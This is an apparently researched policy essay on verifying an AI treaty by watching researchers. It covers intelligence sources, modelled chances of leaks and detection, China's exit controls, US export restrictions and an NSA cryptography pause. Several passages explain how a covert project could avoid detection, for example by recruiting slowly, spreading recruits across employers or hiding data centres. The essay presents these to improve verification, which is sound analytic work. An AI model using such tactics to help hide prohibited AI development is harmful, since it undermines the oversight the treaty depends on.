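Professional profiles show where people say they work, and sometimes what they do there. Analysts could use them to notice that a small logistics company had hired five experts in training large models. The study of chip security devices suggests using open sources in a similar way to find companies that look like fronts for a secret project.

But people write their own profiles, and many don't keep them up to date, so someone who left a company a year ago may still appear to work there. Coverage also varies by country. LinkedIn closed its last local service in China in 2023, so an American agency would have to rely more on Chinese platforms, university pages and company announcements.

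Conference programmes are more reliable because other people can see whether a speaker turned up. A researcher who stops attending a conference after speaking there every year, or who cancels all foreign travel, may have joined a covert project. The reason might also be a new baby, a refused visa or a smaller travel budget. If a state kept all its leading researchers at home, those on a covert project would no longer stand out.

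Border records also have a large gap. A verifying state can see who enters its own territory and perhaps its allies', but it will usually have no record of a researcher who takes a train from Beijing to a closed site elsewhere in China.

Financial intelligence can show who is paying for the work. Scher suggests looking for payments connected with hiring staff or renting AI chips. Banks already report suspicious transactions to governments, and Wasil and colleagues describe a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report led investigators to an international bribery scheme. The authorities made several arrests and seized more than $100 million.

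Such reports would be most useful against a company or private group that bought chips abroad. A state can pay its own citizens through its own banks. Paying 50 specialists $1 million a year each would cost $50 million a year, which a major power could easily include in a military budget. Chips would cost a large project much more than salaries, and buying them would leave more records, but a small team might use chips that its government already owned.

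### Messages and informants

Interception can help confirm a lead. An agency might read a message about a training run. Even if the messages are encrypted, records of who contacted whom might show that six former colleagues had started speaking every day, or that their phones had all stopped transmitting in the same town.

An intelligence agency could intercept much less from a closed site with no outside connections. The agency also has to recognise an important message among millions, and may do so too late, as when American codebreakers identified Klaus Fuchs several years after he had passed on the atomic bomb's design. Harack and colleagues argue that states cannot reliably learn in detail what computations another state is running, but can use unilateral methods to understand its activities in broad terms, such as its investments in chips and power.

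The missing detail can come from human sources, including spies, people who let something slip, and friends or relatives of the researchers. Scher and Thiergart rate human and financial intelligence as highly feasible within a year, meaning that governments already know how to collect it, not that it would reliably expose a hidden team. The rating also assumes political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates.

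Information from a person can settle what satellite images leave uncertain, as it did with Syria's secret nuclear reactor. American analysts had seen a suspicious building in the Syrian desert but could not tell its purpose from above. According to later press accounts, Israeli agents copied photographs of its interior from the computer of Syria's atomic energy chief while he was abroad. Israel bombed the building in September 2007. An AI team's office would look ordinary even from the inside, so agents would need its code, its experiment logs or someone who could explain the work.

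Scher also suggests sting operations, in which officers pretend to recruit for a covert project and see who accepts. Police use this method against drug dealers and terrorists. A government could try it on its own citizens, but trying it on another country's researchers would be dangerous. If Chinese police caught an American officer offering AI specialists illegal work, they might reasonably conclude that the United States was breaking the treaty.

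Informants may also lie, as Curveball did about Iraq, and recruiting a good one can take years. A team of ten carefully chosen people gives an agency few chances to recruit one. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large project with many researchers and chips. They are less confident that it would notice a few people exploring an unconventional approach on ordinary hardware, or work inside military facilities.

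### Whether a treaty would protect this spying

Arms control treaties have protected national technical means since 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty not to interfere with each other's. They also promised not to impede verification through deliberate concealment. Scher and colleagues copied both promises into their draft AI treaty.

Their definition of national technical means covers satellites, aircraft, imagery, signals, cyber operations and other remote sensing. Intercepting a researcher's email could fit, and perhaps hacking a laptop could too. Paying the researcher's colleague for information would not, because the definition does not mention human agents. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly, but their purpose is to sort methods by whether the inspected state must consent, not to interpret a treaty.

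Even the listed methods have limited protection, because the draft requires states to use them in line with generally recognised principles of international law. States have long accepted satellite photography, but breaking into a phone in Beijing is much harder to reconcile with Chinese sovereignty. Lawyers disagree about whether international law forbids spying in peacetime, and states commonly punish foreign spies under their own laws.

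When China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it declared that it firmly opposed the use of espionage or human intelligence to infringe its sovereignty in the name of verification. It would probably object at least as strongly to a clause that let American agencies spy on individual Chinese scientists.

The promise not to conceal would be hard to apply to people. A state that covers a missile silo to block a satellite's view is plainly hiding it, but researchers encrypt their messages for many ordinary reasons. SALT II, which the superpowers signed in 1979 but never brought into force, offers a possible model. It allowed each side to encrypt data from missile tests unless doing so impeded verification. An AI treaty could similarly allow normal encryption and company secrecy but forbid special measures to hide named specialists, though the two sides would still have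 to agree on what was normal.

Scher and colleagues expect governments to spy on each other whatever the treaty permits. China could arrest an American agent without breaking a treaty that doesn't protect human intelligence. The United States could still use what the agent had learned, because the draft allows a state to request a challenge inspection based on any credible information. The test-ban treaty is stricter and requires states to obtain technical evidence for such a request in a manner consistent with international law.

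The draft's protection for whistleblowers makes it even harder to distinguish whistleblowing from spying. It might cover a Chinese engineer who went to the CIA, even though China would probably call that engineer a spy.

### The disclosure dilemma

A government that finds a hidden team may be unable to say how it knows. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to expose another state's violations but hold back because the evidence would reveal their sources and methods. For example, the accused state could work out from a recording of a meeting which room has a microphone, or narrow its search for a source to the eight people who had seen a leaked document.

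The American codebreakers who identified Fuchs had also found evidence against Theodore Hall, another Soviet source at Los Alamos. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but he did not confess. Prosecutors could not use the decoded cables in court without revealing that the United States had broken the Soviet code, and they never charged him.

Intelligence services can also spoil an inspection by withholding evidence for too long. The United States gave the IAEA its evidence about the Syrian reactor in April 2008, seven months after the bombing. By the time inspectors arrived that June, Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building. The agency did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor. A small AI team could remove the evidence of its work much faster than Syria did.

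An international body can help if states trust it with secrets. Acton (2014) explains in *International Verification and Intelligence* that intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of cheating, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to visit a site and confirm or disprove an accusation. An agency can tell the inspectors where to look, and the inspectors can then gather evidence they are free to publish.

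Carnegie and Carson tested this idea with data on intelligence disclosures and on all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that strengthening the IAEA's ability to protect intelligence led states to share more of it and reduced the number of undeclared nuclear facilities. The effect on facilities is harder to isolate, because the IAEA also gained stronger inspection powers in the 1990s. They also found that sharing has a drawback, because states that supply intelligence gain quiet influence over the organisation that receives it.

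The MIRI draft proposes an office to receive intelligence from member states, which should be secure enough for agencies to trust it. The draft suggests a rule, common among intelligence services, that the recipient may not pass information on without the supplier's permission. But it also requires unfiltered sharing with the United States and China, which conflicts with this rule. If France reported a suspected Chinese team, the treaty's technical body would have to show China the report. France would do better to tell the United States privately, but then no neutral inspector would have seen the evidence.

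Governments may also keep quiet about a hidden AI team because exposing it might persuade a third country to start one. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken international rules, because other states learn that cheating is common and feel more threatened by it. A government could instead ask the violator privately to stop, though the violator might just hide the team better.

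Public records about researchers could help a government accuse another state of a violation it had learned about in secret. Suppose an informant reports that six specialists have joined a hidden laboratory. The government could point to their missing papers, outdated profiles and cancelled conference talks, which anyone could check without learning about the informant. These records would show only that the six had stopped appearing in public. If the accused state said they were working on a secret but permitted defence project, the accuser might be unable to disprove this without revealing what the informant had said.

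## How likely a hidden team is to be noticed

No state has yet hidden an AI project from a treaty's inspectors, so there is no track record of how often one would be noticed. The two simple calculations below illustrate what the answer depends on, but their inputs are invented and they are not forecasts. The first estimates the chance that an insider exposes a covert project. The second tests whether the specialists who disappear into it would stand out among people who go quiet for innocent reasons.

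### The chance that someone talks

Suppose a project runs for T years and has N insiders, people who know enough to expose it. Each insider has a small chance, p, of exposing it in any one year, deliberately or by accident. The average number of exposures is p × N × T. If the insiders act independently, the chance of at least one exposure is 1 − e^(−pNT), where e is about 2.718.

With 500 insiders and two years, N × T is 1,000. If p is 0.001, the average number of exposures is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. If p is 0.000004, the chance is 0.4%. The table shows the same calculation for smaller teams over two years.

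| Yearly chance per insider (p) | 10 insiders | 50 insiders | 500 insiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000004 | 0.008% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 0.000245 | 0.5% | 2% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 10% | 63% |

The number of insiders and the number of years affect the result as much as p does, but a verifying state could probably estimate each to within a factor of about five. The values of p in the table differ by a factor of 250, and it is hard to rule any of them out.

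The value of p also determines how much a government can learn from the absence of leaks. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is running a project with 500 insiders. Two years without a leak should lower that estimate to about 8% if p is 0.001, but leave it at almost 20% if p is 0.000004.

### Where the low figure comes from

The figure of 0.000004 comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which argues that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would soon have come to light. Grimes estimated p from three real American secrets. The National Security Agency (NSA) ran PRISM, an internet surveillance programme, for about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. In the Tuskegee study, health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for 25 years. The FBI laboratory used unsound forensic methods, which became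 public six years after the bureau learned of the problem.

Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out. In the formula above, the chance is one half when pNT is 0.69. The NSA had about 30,000 staff over six years, so N × T was 180,000 and p is about 0.000004. The estimate for Tuskegee is nearly the same, with 6,700 people over 25 years. The FBI laboratory had only 500 staff, and its estimate is 0.000245, about 60 times the NSA figure.

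His own formula differs slightly from the one used here because it uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as the yearly rate. For 500 people over two years at p = 0.001, it gives 54% instead of 63%. The two formulas agree when p is very small.

Grimes's original formula allowed the total chance of exposure to fall as insiders died, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. Within weeks, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this for groups whose size changes. It left the estimates of p and the results for groups of constant size as they were.

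The larger problem is that Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff as insiders, although far fewer people would have known about PRISM. He did this deliberately, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt by using the lowest plausible p. If only 300 people knew, the same method gives a p of about 0.0004, and a covert project with 500 insiders would have a 34% chance of exposure over two years instead of 0.4%. The 0.4% is almost certainly too low for a similar project in a similar country, because its p is based on the entire staff while its N counts only the people who know the secret.

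Other problems with the estimate make p too high. Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. Grimes accepts that this may bias his estimate, but thinks he more than offset it by using generous staff numbers. Hagen also considers the three cases too different to combine. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their work in medical journals.

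Hagen points out that a leak may not expose a secret programme. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, said in 2006 that his employer was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and William Binney, also raised the alarm. Little changed until Snowden produced documents. A foreign intelligence service would probably have taken Klein more seriously than the American public did, because it was already looking for such programmes and could have investigated his claim. A verifying state might therefore learn of a covert project from a leak that would not convince a newspaper.

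### Why foreign spies raise the chance

Grimes left out exposure by outsiders. Rival intelligence services would try to recruit a covert AI project's staff and break into their phones. An insider who would never approach a journalist might accept money from a foreign intelligence officer, or carry a hacked phone without knowing it.

The Manhattan Project gives a rough idea of the difference this makes. At least three people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union. If we assume the laboratory employed an average of 3,000 people over two years, that is one source for every 2,000 person-years, or a p of 0.0005. At that rate, a project with 500 insiders would have a 39% chance of exposure in two years. Historians may not know of every spy, however.

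A covert AI project might be harder to penetrate than the Manhattan Project was. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, most of the atomic spies acted out of ideology, and the Manhattan Project couldn't be selective about whom it recruited during a world war. A state that needed only 50 AI researchers could reject anyone whose loyalty it doubted.

Whether insiders expose a project also depends heavily on what they stand to gain or lose. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if insiders would lose little and gain a lot by betraying it. A treaty that offers asylum and rewards makes a project more defectible, while a state that threatens its scientists' relatives makes it less so. The value of p would therefore vary between countries, and would probably be lowest in the states that other treaty members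 most wanted to watch.

### When specialists go quiet

A hidden project can also be noticed without a leak, if too many specialists drop out of sight. Suppose a government watches 5,000 people, roughly the estimated technical staff of the leading AI companies, and an average of 200 drop out of sight each year for innocent reasons. If they do so independently, the yearly total will have a standard deviation of about 14 (the square root of 200), so in about two years out of three it will fall between 186 and 214.

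If a covert project silenced 40 more people in one year, the total would rise to 240, 2.8 standard deviations above normal. Chance alone would produce a total that high about once in 300 years, so the analysts would have good reason to think something had changed. But only one in six of the 240 people on their list would belong to the project.

If the project silences eight people, the total is 208. Innocent variation produces a total at least that high in about three years out of ten, so nobody looking at the total would notice. The project could hide more people by recruiting them slowly. If it recruited its 40 specialists over four years, it would add only ten to each year's total, or 0.7 standard deviations.

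Grouping people by employer can make a small team visible. Suppose the 5,000 specialists work for 50 employers with 100 each, so that four people at each employer go quiet in a normal year. If all eight recruits come from one employer, its total rises from four to 12, and two-thirds of those 12 people belong to the project. A given employer would reach 12 by chance about once in 1,100 years, but analysts watching all 50 would see this happen at one of them about once in 22 years.

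A careful project would recruit one person from each of eight companies, so the number of specialists who go quiet at each company would rise only from four to five. Grouping specialists by city might still reveal the team. If all eight had moved to a city where two specialists normally go quiet each year, the total there would be ten. But each additional grouping makes a false alarm more likely. If the analysts tried ten groupings, each with 50 groups of similar size, they could expect at least one alarm as strong as the 12 at one company in more than a third of years, even if nobody was cheating. They should decide in advance which groupings to use, or treat any alarm only as a reason to look further.

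All these figures assume that people go quiet independently, which isn't true when a company bans publishing. If such bans raised the standard deviation from 14 to 30, an increase of 40 would be only 1.3 standard deviations, and innocent variation would produce an increase that large about once in 11 years. Recruits from outside the watch list wouldn't change the total.

### How long real projects stayed hidden

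Iraq's enrichment programme suggests that p can be very low in a police state. It employed thousands of people, yet stayed largely hidden from the early 1980s until 1991. If 1,000 of them knew enough to expose it over nine years, a p of 0.001 would give nine exposures on average, and the chance of none would be about one in 8,000. Even with a p of 0.000245, the chance of none would be only 11%. Either p was lower than that, or very few of the staff understood what they were working on. But the programme is well known partly because it stayed secret for so long, so it may make p look too low, just as Grimes's exposed cases may make it look too high.

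Syria kept its reactor secret for about six years, from the start of construction around 2001 until 2007. The Manhattan Project stayed secret from Germany's leading physicists but not from the Soviet Union, so the chance that a hidden team is noticed depends on who is looking for it as well as on the team itself.

These cases are less encouraging than the official targets for nuclear inspections. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that the IAEA's modelling standards aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. That target is for noticing that declared material is missing, so it is a poor guide to the chance of finding an undeclared plant, as Iraq's case shows. It therefore doesn't support the paper's inference that inspectors would miss about 10% of undeclared enrichment.

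Published estimates for AI deal mostly with chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China, estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. It also estimates that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage.

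This is an estimate of how long the project would need, but a longer project is also more likely to be exposed. A project with 500 insiders would have a 71% chance of exposure over ten years at the FBI laboratory's rate, compared with 22% over two years. At Grimes's lowest rate, the ten-year chance would be only 2%. Slowing a covert project therefore gives a verifying state more time to catch it, though this helps much less if p is tiny. A breakthrough in algorithms could also let the project finish in less than a decade.

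Scher and colleagues at MIRI think intelligence services would probably notice a large project but might miss a small one. The calculations support the claim about small projects more strongly. A team of ten has at most a 2% chance of exposure over two years at any leak rate in the table, and its members would barely change the number of people who go quiet. For a team of 500, the leakage model puts the chance of exposure anywhere from 0.4% to 63%. Noticing a large project would therefore probably require either a high leak rate p, which active spying might produce, or physical evidence.

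### Adding chips and power

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of ways to find hidden data centres, concludes that satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents (computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips). A site that size usually needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. In a test the paper cites, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

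A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a state actively hiding a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They took the 10-megawatt limit from a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

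Evidence about personnel can help show what a suspicious site is for. Cryptocurrency mines, metal smelters and chemical plants also draw 10 megawatts around the clock, but they don't need experts in training language models. Analysts who find a suspicious building can look for the missing experts there.

Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance that a covert project is operating in a city. They then find a cluster of missing specialists, which is ten times as likely if the project exists as if it doesn't. That raises the probability to 34%. An unexplained power load that is also ten times as likely if the project exists would raise it to 84%, provided the two signs are independent. But a secret, permitted defence laboratory could explain both. After allowing for that explanation, the analysts might judge the power load to be only twice as likely if the project exists, which would make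 the probability 51%.

The two kinds of evidence also tend to fail together. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, so personnel evidence weakens at about the same site sizes as satellite evidence. Suppose half of all covert projects are large and half are small, and that satellites and personnel monitoring each miss 10% of the large ones and 90% of the small ones. Each method then misses half of all projects. If their failures were unrelated, 25% of projects would escape both. In this example 41% escape both, and nearly all of those are small.

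Hiding a site can bring more people into the secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater to avoid satellites and has to hire one of the few companies that have done such work. Burying or disguising a data centre would probably also take more accomplices than building one openly. If 300 builders and suppliers joined 500 researchers as insiders, the chance of exposure over two years at the FBI laboratory's rate would rise from 22% to 32%. For a large project, personnel evidence is therefore most valuable when the state has gone to great lengths to hide the site from satellites.

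Automation would weaken this effect by reducing the number of researchers, though somebody would still have to build and maintain the data centre. Baker and his co-authors suggest that a treaty could require automated AI engineers to be trained to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A state could remove that training or never add it, but the people who did so would know about the violation and could expose it.

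A small team could hide its hardware more easily. Ten people with 100 H100-equivalents wouldn't need cooling towers, specialist builders or an unusual amount of electricity. They would break the MIRI draft's chip limit, but a verifying state would probably find out only if one of the ten talked, a spy recruited one of them, or someone noticed that the chips were missing.

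## How states already control their AI researchers

A hidden team is easier to notice when specialists normally travel, publish and talk to foreigners. China and the United States already restrict this contact, mainly to keep technology from each other.

### China's travel approvals

China has long controlled foreign travel by people in sensitive jobs, including nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. In 2026 it extended these controls to AI specialists at private companies. Bloomberg reported in May that leading staff at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

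The older controls would have missed many of the people who now matter most. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, explains that much of China's AI elite emerged after ChatGPT's release, mostly at large technology companies and private start-ups.

In July the State Council, China's cabinet, published new rules on leaving and entering the country, which took effect on 15 September. The authorities can now stop citizens from leaving if they have broken the rules on exporting technology and their conduct could endanger China's industrial or technological security. Citizens who do something illegal abroad may have to stay in China for six months to three years after they return, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong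 Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told the news agency AFP that China could define these offences vaguely and adjust them easily. He thinks outsiders will learn how far the rules reach only when China applies them.

The State Council's rules target people accused of wrongdoing, while travel approval applies to everyone the government has selected, whether or not it suspects them of anything.

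On 28 September Bloomberg reported that officials had begun telling some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed permission to go abroad, even for a short trip. The wider restrictions cover well-known start-up founders and the heads of companies the government considers strategically important. They are not a blanket ban on travel, as 黃 points out in *怕都跑去美國？* (2026). It is unclear whether the family rule applies to every restricted specialist. Bloomberg's sources expect the government to add more people over time.

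Only the State Council's rules are public. The reports about company staff and their families rely on unnamed sources, and by 1 October the government had not confirmed the details of the family rule. The reports are plausible because China already treated nuclear scientists, and in some cases their relatives, this way. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many AI specialists need approval.

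Bloomberg also reported that the sale of Manus had increased officials' fears of losing technology and talent. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, was founded in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore before the American company Meta bought it for about $2 billion. In April 2026 China ordered the two companies to undo the deal, and Meta began separating their operations and data. Reversing a sale does not take back what engineers have already explained to a new employer, so a government has a reason to control their travel as well. However, 黃 notes that there is no evidence that the Manus sale directly caused the restrictions on specialists and their families.

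### American limits on sharing technology

American controls restrict who may see a technology more than who may travel. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), and the company may need a licence from the Commerce Department. For example, a Californian chip designer might need a licence before letting a Chinese colleague open a controlled design file or discussing the design with them. The rules exempt permanent residents and people with asylum, and do not cover research that scientists have published or are free to publish.

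These rules have long affected chip designers but have had much less effect on people who train AI models. A rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled the weights of some advanced models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* recounts.

The administration then imposed a broader restriction on Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 a Commerce Department letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the order reportedly followed a warning that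 researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

A second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to its models, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

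The order may have exceeded the department's powers. Mayer Brown notes that officials had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. Even so, the government had cut a laboratory's foreign researchers off from its best models within a day. According to Just Security, the government does not publish the kind of letter it used, and this one became known because Anthropic announced it.

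Another American rule restricts whom specialists may work for. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories develop or make advanced chips. The rule applies wherever they live and even if they use no American technology. American equipment suppliers quickly withdrew staff from Chinese plants. The department later exempted people who work for companies based in the United States or many allied countries, so the rule now mainly affects Americans employed by Chinese firms. It does not cover training AI models on advanced chips.

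The Wall Street Journal used company filings and websites to identify some of the people affected. It found at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 Chinese chip companies. An intelligence service could do the same, at least for people senior enough to appear in such documents.

AI laboratories run their own background checks. The US government does not generally vet their staff, but it has records on many of the foreign ones. A company that sponsors a specialist for an H-1B work visa must describe the job and certify whether the person will need an export licence. If the specialist moves to another company, the new employer must file again. Together, these forms are a partial register of foreign AI staff, but they do not cover American citizens or permanent residents.

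### The pause in cryptography research

Government vetting may soon go further in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and bank payments. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA that their AI systems were making unexpectedly fast progress on problems related to breaking encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal it.

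The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The report cited people familiar with the matter, and neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed it by the next day, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

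*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a later Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two sources who described a wider pause and stricter plans. They said that Anthropic had been holding back since October and that Google had all but stopped in November. The NSA was considering requiring security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work. It might also demand to see any important code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

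A security clearance would give the government a detailed file on each researcher. Applicants list their relatives, foreign contacts, past addresses and debts, and clearance holders must report their foreign travel. The government often requires clearances for company staff who work on its secret projects, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

The companies accepted much of this in public. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography and had told the government. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not mention a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries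 from making similar discoveries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

According to Geo News, the pause frustrated some AI researchers and cryptographers, and some foreign cryptographers risked losing access to their own work if the government classified it. The companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign staff or reserve important research for Americans. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the policy to fail because foreign companies can do the same mathematics.

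### Lists that belong to the inspected state

These controls show that governments can identify many of the people a treaty would need to monitor. China must have some kind of list to decide whose travel needs approval, and the family rule requires it to know who the researchers' spouses and children are. The United States could build a similar list from visa forms, security clearances and the companies' staff records.

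But these lists were not designed for a treaty. China's reported controls emphasise founders and executives, who know company secrets and can sell a business. An engineer who can keep 10,000 chips working together might be more useful to a covert project. The people who could leak technology will overlap with those who could run a frontier training run, but a list of either group could omit important members of the other.

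The inspected state also controls these lists, and could leave a covert project's staff off the register it gives to inspectors. Inspectors might still catch the omission by checking the register against the state's travel list, which was made for another purpose. Suppose the register has 3,950 names, but 4,000 AI specialists need approval from the border authorities to travel. Inspectors could ask about the 50 who appear only on the travel list. Iraq's personnel records were useful in a similar way. A state would be reluctant to hand over its travel list and could edit it first, but it would then have to keep two sets of records consistent, and a border official or airline employee might notice the difference.

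A verifying state could record the names of some AI researchers before a treaty begins. Conference programmes from before 2026 show which Chinese specialists spoke abroad, and American visa records show which foreigners worked at American laboratories. China cannot later remove names from these records.

### Fewer trips and fewer chances to defect

Analysts would look for specialists who have stopped travelling abroad, and travel controls make that sign less informative. Suppose 10% of ordinary specialists make no foreign trips in a normal year, compared with 90% of those in a covert project. If analysts think a specialist has a 1% chance of being in the project, a year without foreign travel raises that to about 8%. Now suppose travel controls keep 80% of ordinary specialists at home and 96% of those in the project. A year without foreign travel then raises the chance to only 1.2%. These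 numbers are invented, but the effect will be large if most of the leading specialists stop travelling.

Trips abroad also give foreign intelligence services access to people and their devices. Israeli agents reportedly copied photographs of Syria's secret reactor while the country's atomic energy chief was abroad. A researcher who never leaves China is much harder for an American intelligence officer to approach, and is less likely to have foreign friends who would notice a sudden change of job.

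The MIRI draft offers asylum to whistleblowers, but this is much less useful to people who need their government's permission to leave the country. On paper, Iraqi scientists could have brought a spouse and children to an interview abroad. Under the reported Chinese rules, a specialist allowed to attend a conference abroad might have to leave them at home, and so would have a strong reason to return and stay silent.

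The controls would also obstruct the ideal whistleblower scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, in which each participant regularly travels alone to a neutral place. Negotiators could require governments to let registered specialists make these trips without seeking approval for each one. The trips would have to be compulsory, or the government might suspect anyone who chose to go. A government that feared losing its best researchers could instead offer a secured building at home, as Baker and his co-authors propose, but a whistleblower there would still be within its reach.

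### Telling a covert project from protected research

The arrangement the NSA reportedly wants would look much like a covert project to Chinese analysts. A small team with security clearances would work on powerful unreleased models, and the government would see the team's results first. The companies would publish little, and foreign colleagues might have to leave the team. Under an AI treaty, the analysts could notice all of this and still not know whether the team was studying encryption or doing research the treaty restricted.

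American analysts would have the same difficulty with a DeepSeek engineer who stopped travelling and publishing. China could say that it was protecting a lawful company's methods from American competitors, whether or not that was true. Because it introduced the controls before any treaty existed, it could also truthfully say that it had not designed them to hide a violation.

The cryptography pause became public, which suggests that secrets of this kind are hard to keep at American companies. The Information, a technology news site, reported a pause at OpenAI on 30 November, roughly five months after the private talks began. If 500 people knew about the talks or the pause throughout that period, one leak would imply that each insider had about a 0.005 chance per year of exposing the secret. That is five times the highest rate used earlier to estimate the chance that a covert project leaks.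 But 500 is a guess, and a covert project might leak less often because it would try to recruit people who supported its work, whereas some of these insiders resented the pause.

Reporters have learned about China's controls too, but in less detail and without official confirmation. Anthropic could announce the June order, and its customer could challenge it in court. A Chinese company would risk much more by opposing its government so openly. China would therefore probably learn more from American newspapers than the United States would from Chinese ones, and the United States would need formal inspections more.

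Existing laws could also obstruct those inspections. If Chinese interviewers or auditors saw or heard about controlled technology in an American laboratory, American law would treat this as an export to China. In China, a researcher who answered an American inspector's questions might break technology export rules, which could now lead to an exit ban. Both countries would have to exempt treaty inspections from these laws and make clear that the exemption covers classified work. Otherwise a government could declare a team and still refuse to let its members answer questions.

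## Civil liberties and the safety of the people watched

Two governments can agree to exempt inspectors from their export laws, but they have less freedom to set aside the rights of the researchers, most of whom would never break the treaty. Under personnel monitoring, officials would keep files on these people, question them and limit what they could publish. If a hostile state obtained the files, the researchers' lives could also be in danger.

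### What the human rights covenants allow

Two UN treaties from 1966 protect most of the rights at stake. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers privacy, freedom of movement and freedom of expression. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires states to respect the freedom that scientific research needs. The United States has ratified only the first covenant, and China only the second.

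Governments may limit all these rights. They can restrict movement or expression if a law provides for the restriction and it is necessary for a purpose such as national security. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that oversees the covenant on civil and political rights, also requires that a restriction be capable of achieving its purpose, intrude less than any alternative that would work, and be proportionate to the interest it protects. The committee applies a similar test to privacy. Limits on scientific freedom must have a basis in law and promote the general welfare.

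If inspectors put monitoring software on researchers' work laptops, it would record private messages and job applications along with any forbidden code. At a declared laboratory, this would probably still be justifiable if only signs of restricted research left the company. Monitoring the same people's home computers would be much harder to justify, because inspectors could learn most of what they need from the laboratory's own code and records.

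Tracking where people work could lead to controls on where they may go. In 1999 the UN Human Rights Committee said that a state may not stop someone from leaving merely because they know state secrets. China's exit controls on AI specialists would be hard to defend by that standard, though China has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, on which it is based. The best defence of the MIRI draft is that it would track job changes without requiring anyone to seek permission for them.

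Some might go further than monitoring researchers. *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* (Frazier, 2025) suggests, without endorsing the idea, that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by monitoring about 50 of its researchers who had spent time at American institutions and impeding their return to China. This would have meant detaining or obstructing students and visiting scholars who had done nothing wrong, many of whom would probably have been stopped before DeepSeek existed.

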